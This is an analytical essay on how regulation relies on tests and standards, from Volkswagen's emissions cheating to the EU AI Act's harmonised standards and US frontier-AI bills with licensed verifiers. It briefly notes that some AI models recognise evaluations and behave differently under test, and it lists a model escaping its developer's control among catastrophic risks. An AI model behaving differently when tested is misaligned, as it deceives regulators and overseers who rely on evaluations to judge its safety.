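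A test can sample only a few of the conditions in which people will use a product. Lowering emissions may reduce an engine's power or fuel economy, so a manufacturer that knows the test conditions has an incentive to lower emissions only in those conditions. It can do this without detecting the test, by tuning the engine for the tested speeds, which may be hard to distinguish from ordinary engineering. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* compares the practice to "teaching to the test". Software that detects the test is a more extreme version, because it can make the product behave differently outside the test even under the same conditions.

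Some critics blame the regulator. An article from the Independent Institute objects that the truck engines met the EPA's standard precisely, using the EPA's own test and controls the agency had approved. This is a good defence if the law requires only a pass in the laboratory, but a poor one if the law limits exhaust emissions in use and treats the laboratory result as evidence. A rule written around a test should therefore state whether passing the test is the requirement itself or only evidence that the requirement is met.

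Europe has since added road tests to the approval of new cars. It began work on them before the Volkswagen scandal. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, covering more than 6,400 kilometres, and most of the European data came from members of a European Commission group that was already preparing the change. The new procedure took effect in stages from 2017. A later ICCT review of tests on diesels from before that date found "suspicious" NOx levels in 77 to 100 per cent of tests and vehicle averages. The ICCT set this threshold itself, and exceeding it does not prove that a car had an illegal device, but the result suggests that the laboratory test had failed well beyond Volkswagen.

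Traffic, weather and hills vary from one road test to the next. This variation makes a test harder for a car's software to detect, but it also makes results harder to compare.

### Would prescriptive rules have done better?

*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) notes that many people see New Zealand's experience as the classic example of how not to do performance-based regulation. But prescriptive rules have failed in similar ways. In Vancouver, under a quite different system of regulation, more than half of about 800 condominium complexes built between 1980 and 1995 leaked. May, quoted by Layton, thought New Zealand's problems would have arisen under the old rules too, but that officials would very likely have caught them before they became a crisis.

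A prescriptive rule could have required a drainage gap behind the cladding, but whoever wrote it would have had to know that the new walls needed one. Builders told Hunn and colleagues that drainage and proper flashings would have added little to the cost of a house. The large housing companies that used tried and tested designs generally avoided the leaks, which suggests that these designs protected buyers as much as any rule did.

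Firms can also game prescriptive rules. If a law required every diesel car to have a particular exhaust-cleaning device, an inspector could easily confirm that it was installed, but software could still turn it down on the road. Prescriptive rules work best when the required feature only has to be present to be effective, like a second staircase.

### What would have prevented each failure

The two failures called for different remedies. In New Zealand, a precise limit on moisture would have given checkers something to enforce, and better-trained certifiers might have refused the cladding. Surprise tests would have done little there, because hardly anyone ran the test that had already been published. Volkswagen already faced a precise limit, and even a perfectly competent laboratory would have passed its cars, but surprise tests would have made its software much less useful.

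Neither approval system routinely checked products in use, although systematic checks would have helped in both cases. Opening up a sample of walls a few years after construction would have revealed the rot, and tests of only three cars, funded by a small research grant, exposed the diesel problem.

The New Zealand case implies that when a rule relies on a test, the law must say who runs the test and must not accept a certificate issued without one. The test should also cover the product as people will use it, because an AI model can behave differently once a company has connected it to tools and other software, much as a wall can leak even if its panels are sound. If developers may choose and pay their own auditors, regulators have to stop them from choosing the most lenient one.

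The diesel case implies that a regulator should vary the test, keep some of its conditions secret and compare the results with behaviour in use. This applies especially to AI, because some models can recognise an evaluation without being programmed to. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the test, so investigators at least had code to look for and people to question.

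## How the EU AI Act gives standards legal effect

Since 1985, the EU has written product laws that state only "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to European standards bodies, a method it called the New Approach. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, applies this method to AI. As with small aircraft in the United States, a public authority has to accept each standard before companies gain any legal benefit from following it. No such standard exists yet for the most capable models, and a code of practice serves in its place.

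### From legal requirement to cited standard

Under the AI Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants is the provider of a high-risk system. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system, mostly in general terms, on subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) notes that the Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" without specifying what level is appropriate or how a provider could justify one.

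To fill in the detail, the European Commission sends a standardisation request to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Their training slides, *From Policy to Practice* (2026), describe the request as a precondition for citing a standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The two bodies may reject a request, but they cannot accept one on conditions, such as funding.

The European Commission made its first request for AI standards, M/593, in May 2023, before the Act was final. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), usually called M/613, replaced it to match the adopted text. M/613 covers standards in ten areas. Eight concern the system itself, from risk management to cybersecurity, and two concern conformity assessment and the provider's quality management. Where applicable, the standards must include testing procedures and objectively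 verifiable criteria.

Standardisation request M/613 expires on 28 February 2027. After that date CEN and CENELEC have no legal basis for offering the standards to the Commission, and only a new request can extend the period. The work missed its August 2025 deadline, and CEN and CENELEC (2025) then aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026, only two months before the request expires.

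JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the harmonised standards. Experts join through their national standards bodies, which vote on the text after a public enquiry. Each harmonised standard has an annex, known as Annex Z, that matches its clauses to the legal requirements they cover. A standard may cover only some of the requirements, but the annex must show accurately which ones. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. They explain the law and warn of problems early, but they have no vote and do not draft.

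The Commission then checks the finished standard against both the law and the request. It has often relied on outside consultants for this work, but for AI it decided to use its own staff. Its checklist includes whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether the tests are reproducible. In an interim review in February 2025, about a dozen officials examined all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission also ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system, because the standard's concept of risk and its objectives differ from the Act's.

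If the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. Until then, following the standard gives a provider no presumption of conformity. As of February 2026, the Commission had not cited any standard under the AI Act.

### What the presumption proves

If the European Commission cites an accuracy standard and the recruitment company follows it, an authority that thinks the software is too inaccurate must rebut the presumption of conformity. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission described manufacturers that rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant". This is too strong if taken literally, because an authority can still rebut the presumption.

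The authority can also check whether the company followed the standard, for example by rerunning the tests. The presumption covers only the legal requirements listed in the standard's Annex Z, so an accuracy standard doesn't help the company in a dispute about the system's logs.

The largest gap is the lack of acceptance thresholds. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the relevant standard offers general accuracy metrics and guidance on method but does not specify how accurate a system must be before it can be sold. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* predicts that the accuracy standards will deal mainly with procedure, because uses of AI vary so much and scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates.

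The recruitment company might measure its error rate exactly as the standard prescribes, document its reasons and settle on a rate of 15 per cent. The presumption would help it defend the measurement and the documentation, but whether 15 per cent is "appropriate" would remain a legal question, and the rate could still be found inappropriate.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Article 53 requires their providers to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. Their providers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

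*Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* extends the presumption of conformity to the duties for general-purpose AI models. A developer that followed a cited standard on model evaluation would therefore be presumed to meet the duties that standard covers. However, lawmakers added general-purpose models late in the negotiations, and Gardhouse and colleagues explain that formal standardisation did not suit the short timetable. Lawmakers provided for a code of practice to fill the gap.

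Under Article 56, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, encourages and facilitates the drafting of the code and may invite model providers and national authorities to take part. The AI Office and the AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, assess whether the code covers the legal duties and publish their view of its adequacy. The Article also provides for revising the code, in particular as standards emerge.

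The first code appeared in July 2025. The European Commission presents the code's transparency and copyright chapters as a way to show compliance with Article 53, and its safety and security chapter as a way to show compliance with Article 55. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused to sign. The code often asks providers to choose measures they consider appropriate and justify the choice, so two signatories can follow it in rather different ways.

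Articles 53(4) and 55(2) set out the routes to compliance in almost the same words. Providers may rely on the code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Complying with a harmonised standard gives them a presumption of conformity for the duties it covers. Providers who use neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

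| Route | Legal effect | Main burden in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Following a cited harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity for the duties covered | The Commission must show that the provider still fell short |
| Following the code of practice | Recognised way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption | The provider relies on its adherence as evidence, and the Commission need not rebut a presumption |
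| Other means | No recognition in advance | The provider must show that its own method is adequate |

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help attackers break into networks, finds the risk acceptable and releases the model. The AI Office later concludes that the testing was too weak. If the developer had followed a cited standard that prescribed this test, the Office would have to explain why the standard's test was not enough. If the developer had followed the code, it could point to the Commission's endorsement of the code, but the Office could decide on the evidence as a whole. A developer with its own method would first have to persuade the Office that the method was sound.

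Following the code still helps a developer in practice. The Commission would find it awkward to punish a developer for doing exactly what an endorsed code recommends, and Article 101 requires it to take commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. Signing the code is not enough if the developer doesn't keep those commitments.

As adopted in 2024, Article 56 also allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission has endorsed the code but has not given it general validity. Digital Policy Alert reports that the Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026, asking the Commission, among other things, for its reasoning on general validity. That status would give the code firmer legal standing, but Articles 53 and 55 reserve the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards.

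These differences began to matter in August 2026. On 2 August, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and on 24 August it sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### No request yet for models with systemic risk

Neither of the Commission's two AI standardisation requests covers the duties in Article 55. All ten areas in M/613 concern AI systems, and its legal basis is the rules for high-risk systems. The Commission also says in its published answers on AI standards that the standards now in preparation are specific to high-risk systems. JTC 21 could in principle draft a standard on frontier models on its own initiative, but the Commission could not cite it without a request.

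The high-risk standards will not cover the kind of risk that Article 55 addresses, such as a frontier model helping someone attack a power grid. For example, a recruitment company may have built its software on another developer's frontier model. Once the standards exist, the company can use them to show that its software keeps proper logs and allows human oversight, but not to establish whether the underlying model could help with such an attack.

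Article 40 requires the Commission to issue its requests for standards "without undue delay", including requests on the duties of model providers "as applicable". More than two years after the Act entered into force, the Commission has not issued the requests on model providers' duties. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission is postponing these standards to test the code of practice first. The words "as applicable" may give the Commission some freedom over timing, but they are hard to read as permission to wait indefinitely.

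The Commission must also consult an advisory forum of outside stakeholders when it prepares a request. The forum did not exist when the Commission adopted M/613. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it has since held its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, and elected its chairs.

There is a reasonable case for waiting. The committee that wrote the small-aircraft standards could start from decades of detailed rules, and a few years of experience with the code would give JTC 21 at least some comparable material. If a standard is written too early, developers could also be presumed to comply with the Act after passing weak tests. Until there is a standard, however, the AI Office must judge each developer's evidence without an agreed test method.

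### How the Commission can reject or replace a standard

The Commission's main power is to refuse citation. It can also cite a standard but withhold the presumption from particular clauses. Unlike the FAA, it does not rewrite the technical content, so a flawed text would have to go back to the committee. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission says the standards bodies are responsible for the technical content, provided that they follow EU procedure and the text matches the law's essential requirements.

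This division of labour keeps officials from writing engineering rules they may not fully understand. But one flawed clause can delay a standard or leave a gap in its legal coverage, and the committee decides how quickly to fix the clause.

After a standard is cited, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection under Article 11 of the EU's standardisation regulation, arguing that the standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements. The Commission then keeps, restricts or withdraws the citation. A consumer group or rival developer cannot lodge an objection itself and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

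Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", as a fallback if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, neglect fundamental rights or deliver something that does not match the request. It may do so only if no suitable standard has been cited or is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. Common specifications bring the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. A provider that departs from them must justify its alternative as at least equivalent. The Commission repeals them once it cites a standard on the same subject.

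The missed deadline in M/613 appears to satisfy part of this test for high-risk systems. But the Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it was not planning common specifications and might issue guidance instead, though it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Article 41 also covers frontier models, but the Commission cannot yet use this power for them because each of the article's grounds requires the Commission to have already requested standards. Article 56 would separately have let the Commission set common rules if the code had been late or inadequate.

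The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration in how the Commission oversees the AI standards. It concluded that the standards undergo meaningful substantive review before approval. But the detailed evidence the Commission gave in February could cover only reviews of drafts, so it gave little indication of how strict the Commission would be with a finished standard that industry was waiting for.

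The rules behind these powers may change. The law firm MAAK Law notes that the Commission's plans for product law include revising standardisation and that a proposal has followed.

### Two court cases on privately written standards

The Court of Justice settled the legal status of cited standards in James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt. James Elliott Construction had built a youth centre in Dublin with crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, which can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The builder sued under the contract of sale, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such material. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the standard, given that a private body had written it.

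In October 2016 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because the standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal. The Court relied partly on the Commission's control over the process, since the Commission requests the standard, monitors the work and decides whether to publish the reference. National courts can therefore refer questions about the meaning of an AI standard to the Court, which has final authority over the answer even if the committee that wrote the standard disagrees.

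The judgment dealt with interpretation, and it is less clear how closely judges would examine whether a standard's technical content is good enough. A challenger could contest the Commission's decision to cite the standard, because that decision is an EU legal act. But the EU courts accept direct challenges from private parties only under narrow conditions, so most opponents would have to raise the issue in a national court. Judges may also hesitate to overrule engineers on a test method.

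The Court also held that the presumption did not bind the Irish judges when they decided whether the rock was fit for sale under ordinary sales law. By the same reasoning, a frontier developer that followed a cited standard could rely on the presumption against the AI Office but could not count on it to defeat a customer's claim for breach of contract.

Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts, brought the second case with the Irish group Right to Know. They asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that ruling. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

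The Court gave people a right to obtain cited standards from the Commission on request, and M/613 acknowledges that the AI standards may be subject to such requests. The Court did not abolish copyright in standards or order CEN and CENELEC to put them online. Standards bodies earn part of their income from selling copies, so broad free access may require someone else to pay for the drafting.

The two cases leave the drafting stage largely closed, even though outsiders have the best chance of changing a standard before the vote. The Commission argues that the public has no equivalent right to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions because a standard becomes part of EU law only on citation, although anyone can comment during the public enquiry. The European Ombudsman's April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026),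 notes that the Court took no position on access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. In the November decision, the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and suggested how.

### Whether a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

Critics object that a standard is not really voluntary if every other route costs much more, and that a private committee would then in effect be writing the law. For some products, the Act itself creates the extra cost. Under Article 43, the provider of a biometric system may assess its own product if it fully applies harmonised standards. Otherwise, it must go through a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a member state.

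Providers of most other high-risk systems assess their own products whether or not they follow a standard, but the choice affects the evidence they use to show compliance. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* points out that without standards, every provider would have to invent its own proof and every assessor would have to judge unfamiliar material. A small start-up without a lawyer will probably follow the standard. Ahern (2025) notes in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that taking part in a sandbox, where firms test products under a regulator's supervision, brings no presumption of conformity, so sandboxes are no substitute for standards.

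Harmonised standards are formally optional, and BSI, the British standards body, calls them "one possible way" to approach compliance. More importantly, a firm has to prove that it meets the Act whether or not a standard exists. A standard makes this easier for firms that follow it, and a firm that declines is roughly where it would have been without one.

This reply is right about the cost of evidence but does not fully answer the objection. Customers may insist on the standard, and an authority may use it to judge evidence from firms that don't follow it. A firm with a safer but unusual method could then spend more than its competitors to show that its method is no worse. In the biometric case, the law deliberately treats firms that follow the standard differently from those that don't.

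Frontier developers have more freedom than the start-up because most are large companies that already run their own evaluations, and Article 55 does not require those that depart from a standard to use a notified body. Meta's refusal to sign the code also suggests that a large developer will use another route when it dislikes the official one. But this is weak evidence about standards, because Meta gave up no presumption of conformity by refusing, and the AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026. Refusing a cited standard would be more expensive because the developer would lose the presumption, and a smaller developer of a systemic-risk model might not be able to afford it.

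## American laws and bills: disclosed standards, licensed verifiers and government-set rules

American law has no equivalent of the European presumption of conformity for frontier models. The states that regulate these models require developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and they treat standards mainly as a subject the framework must discuss. The main bills in Congress would license private firms to judge developers, or have the government set safety standards and test the models itself, rather than rely on standards bodies.

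### What the states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a frontier AI framework describing their approach to subjects including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). The framework must also describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

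A developer satisfies SB 53's clause on standards by describing its approach. It could state, for example, that it reviews ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework once a year and adopts whatever it finds useful. The rest of the list works the same way. The developer has to explain how it defines a dangerous capability, but the law sets no acceptance threshold and prescribes no test. A developer can therefore comply with the law while committing to very little in its framework.

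The law has more force once the framework is public, because the developer must then follow it or risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This also gives developers a reason to draft vaguely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law and argued that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. The dispute was over how to interpret a document that OpenAI had written and could change if it published its reasons.

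SB 53 contains one means of compliance, which covers only incident reports. Developers send these reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting for developers to follow instead. A legislature could take the same approach to evaluations if a suitable standard existed.

New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025 and then amended it to follow California's law closely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* groups the two laws together when comparing them with a federal draft. Both state laws define catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident and use revenue only to identify large developers. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Neither state lets a developer prove that its model is safe enough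 by following a standard.

Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, adding outside audits to this model. An audit's value depends on the criteria the auditor uses. If the auditor checks the developer only against its own framework, the auditor can identify broken commitments but has no basis for objecting to weak ones.

Texas's affirmative defence gives a recognised framework more legal effect than any of these three laws does, since a company that follows the NIST framework can escape liability. But the Texas law mainly prohibits deliberate misuse, such as building a system to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. It does not require anyone to evaluate a model for catastrophic risk, so the defence does little to address the risk that a frontier model could help someone attack a power grid.

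### From regulatory markets to licensed verifiers

The main American alternative to consensus standards is a market in private regulators. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and developed it in a 2023 paper. They argued that governments lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, and that industry self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. Under their scheme, the government sets the outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators to achieve them, and requires each company to hire one. The regulators compete to find better methods, and the government can withdraw their licences.

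Self-driving cars show how this could work. A government might set a maximum rate of serious crashes per million miles and let each private regulator choose its own inspections and tests. After a year, officials could count the crashes and close down any private regulator whose clients had too many, without having to understand its tests. Catastrophes from frontier models are too rare for this approach, so a careless private regulator may have as clean a record as a careful one for years.

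Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposed a voluntary version of this arrangement. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that opted in, and those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. This resembles the Texas defence, with a private certifier in place of a written framework. The offer would attract only developers that expect such lawsuits, and someone harmed by a certified developer's model might have nobody to sue who could pay damages.

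On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a compulsory scheme, described in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, would have licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, compared the IVOs' work to a crash test and stressed that CAISI would decide what risk was acceptable, together with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. This is close to the division of labour Clark and Hadfield envisaged, in which government sets the outcome and private firms determine the method.

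### What counts as acceptable risk in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a reworked bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. Trahan has since replaced the text, but the July version sets out in detail how licensed verification would work.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers:

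- Every frontier developer, meaning anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations, must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a framework, register, and hire an auditor each year.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also retain an IVO.

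*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts roughly five companies in the top tier.

The bill's list of subjects for the published framework follows California's, but where SB 53 names standards, the bill's list covers how the developer incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". A guidance note from an industry group fits that phrase as well as an ISO standard does. Unlike California's law, the bill creates a regulator, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The 1995 Act that directs federal agencies to use consensus standards would presumably apply to that work, so the regulations could still incorporate standards.

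Verifiers would judge the top tier against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

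This is most naturally read as an expected-value test. Suppose one verifier estimates that a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion and has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes. A second verifier who estimates the chance at 1 in 10 would calculate an expected loss of $200 billion and fail the same model. Testing what the model can do would not show which verifier is right, because the chance of disaster also depends on who uses the model and how well the safeguards hold.

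The benefits are no easier to estimate, and the bill does not specify what to compare them with. If last year's model already provides most of the same benefits, the new one may add little except risk. The developer will usually know most about the expected benefits, but also has a strong incentive to be optimistic about them. The definition also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, and it requires no further safeguard once the benefits outweigh the risk, even if a cheap one would halve the risk.

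The July bill replaces CAISI's judgement with a formula, but each verifier has to supply the numbers, which in aviation the FAA supplied itself.

### The verifier's methods and its licence

Under the FRONTIER Act, an applicant for an IVO licence submits a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan must set out the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods the applicant will use to judge a developer. It must also explain how the applicant will prescribe corrections, check that the developer makes them, and keep its own methods up to date with frontier development. The plan must name subcontractors and describe staff qualifications.

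To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. This is a little like the FAA accepting a means of compliance, but one firm writes the plan for its own use. The firm need not hold an open meeting, balance interests or answer objections, and the licensing provisions do not require it to publish the plan. Two licensed verifiers could use different tests, so their verdicts on competing models might not be comparable.

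The word "ensure" sets a demanding standard in a field with few agreed tests. A strict Under Secretary might license nobody for a long time, which would also delay verification, because very large developers need not retain a verifier until a year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets its licence. A lenient one might accept a plan that only sounds rigorous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that proposals for a federal framework rest on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist.

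The verifier would assess the developer continuously, covering models used only internally as well as those released. It would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore could not see the report first and negotiate a softer version, though it might still press the verifier before the report was sent. Suppose the verifier finds that a developer's monitoring of an internal coding model is too weak. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer would send the opinion and other details to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report.

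A verifier must file a supplement within seven days of concluding that new information or new capabilities undermine its last six-monthly report. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce an earlier finding. This last power is valuable because it is the closest the bill comes to checking whether two competent verifiers would reach the same verdict.

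A bad report would not by itself take a model off the market. The penalties in the verification section apply to a developer that fails to retain a verifier, denies it access, misses a report or misleads the regulator, but not to one whose mitigation the verifier finds inadequate. The Under Secretary could make some corrections compulsory by regulation, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. That leaves a wide range of risks, worse than "acceptable" but not "imminent", for which a developer could receive a critical report, publish most of it and keep the model on the market. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the proposal "still a visibility bill at heart", though one with strong enforcement powers.

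The bill is harsher on verifiers. An IVO loses its licence if its plan is materially misleading, if it departs seriously from the plan, if it is no longer independent, or if the "evolution of technology" makes its methods obsolete. It also loses the licence if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not carry out.

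A standards committee faces no similar penalty. When the FAA or the European Commission declines an outdated standard, the committee members keep their jobs and can take years over the next edition. A verifier that could lose its whole business has a strong reason to update its methods. But someone has to decide that a method is obsolete, and the bill only provides for expert panels to advise the Under Secretary on licences. Officials might also hesitate to close a verifier, because if there were two licensed verifiers for five developers, closing one could leave several of the world's most powerful models without an assessor.

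### Independence and payment

The U.S. House of Representatives text sets different independence rules for its two kinds of outside checker. The annual auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The audit report must name the staff involved, describe any conflicts of interest and explain the method.

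IVOs have the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough, and the bill leaves most of the detail about them to regulation. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest, make IVOs report their funding sources, and require them to audit their own staff and leadership for ties to the industry. The verification section does not expressly ban payment by results, although the regulations could do so. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether there are enough IVOs and how independent they are.

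Illinois has also chosen outside audits, so the same problem arises there because the auditor has a commercial client. A ban on contingent fees stops an auditor from earning more for a favourable result, but the auditor still has a reason to be lenient to win future contracts. An auditor with only five possible clients could lose a large part of its income if it became known as severe, even if every fee were fixed in advance. Private building certifiers in New Zealand had the same incentive.

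The July bill gives verifiers a reason to resist client pressure, since the Under Secretary can revoke the licence of a verifier that approves models that turn out to be inadequately protected. Sending reports to the regulator and the client at the same time also helps. Having the regulator choose the verifier, or pay it from a levy on developers, would go further by removing the client's power to dismiss a strict one.

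The bill would also make licensed IVOs immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. A victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. An IVO that followed the Act and the Under Secretary's regulations, guidelines or recommendations could not, as a matter of law, have committed such misconduct. The July text therefore gives verifiers stronger legal protection for following official guidance than it gives developers.

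There is a practical case for immunity, because insurers would be reluctant to cover a small testing firm against a catastrophe costing billions, and many of New Zealand's building certifiers closed because they lost their insurance. But immunity removes one of the few reasons to be careful that does not depend on the regulator noticing careless work, and the regulator may not notice until something goes wrong.

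Anthropic has circulated a weaker version of the scheme. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), relaying Politico's reporting, describes evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers. Developers may pay the evaluators if the payment does not depend on the results. Registration normally has fewer requirements than licensing, so the scheme's strength depends on what the department checks before registering evaluators.

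### The revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR and SAFE AI

By early December 2026, the proposals in Congress had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of them: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. None is law, but all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

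The largest change to the FRONTIER Act concerns state laws. The June draft would have displaced them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill narrowed the preemption to new state obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, which names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws.

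The Institute for Security and Technology feared that Congress could remove working state laws quickly, while the federal tests and assessors meant to replace them took years to build. Under the revised bill, California's disclosures and Illinois's audits would stay in place if the federal system were slow to start. But the bill would not provide the uniformity that many of the July bill's supporters wanted. In a statement published by Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters praised the July version for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision, although Trahan has said that the two are still talking.

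The revised FRONTIER Act keeps IVOs and, according to Hashim and colleagues, sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, also relies on IVOs but requires developers to obtain a licence for the model itself before releasing it. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that legislation should require "truly independent monitors" inside every AI company, which he called one of the most promising suggestions.

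The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government. CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow and to maintain specified levels of human oversight, which in practice would let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

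| Proposal | Who assesses the model | How the government could stop it | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Licensed IVOs | Emergency order, if the risk is imminent | Overridden on some subjects |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | IVOs | Power to block dangerous models | Kept |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | No release without approval | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Power to block release, and emergency orders | Kept |

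The MONITOR Act changes the verifier's position substantially. Under the July FRONTIER text, a developer could release a model while it argued with its IVO. If release needs approval, each day of delay costs the developer money, so it will press the verifier harder for a quick, favourable result. A licence therefore makes the verifier's independence more important. It also makes a vague test more harmful, because the developer cannot know in advance what it has to show.

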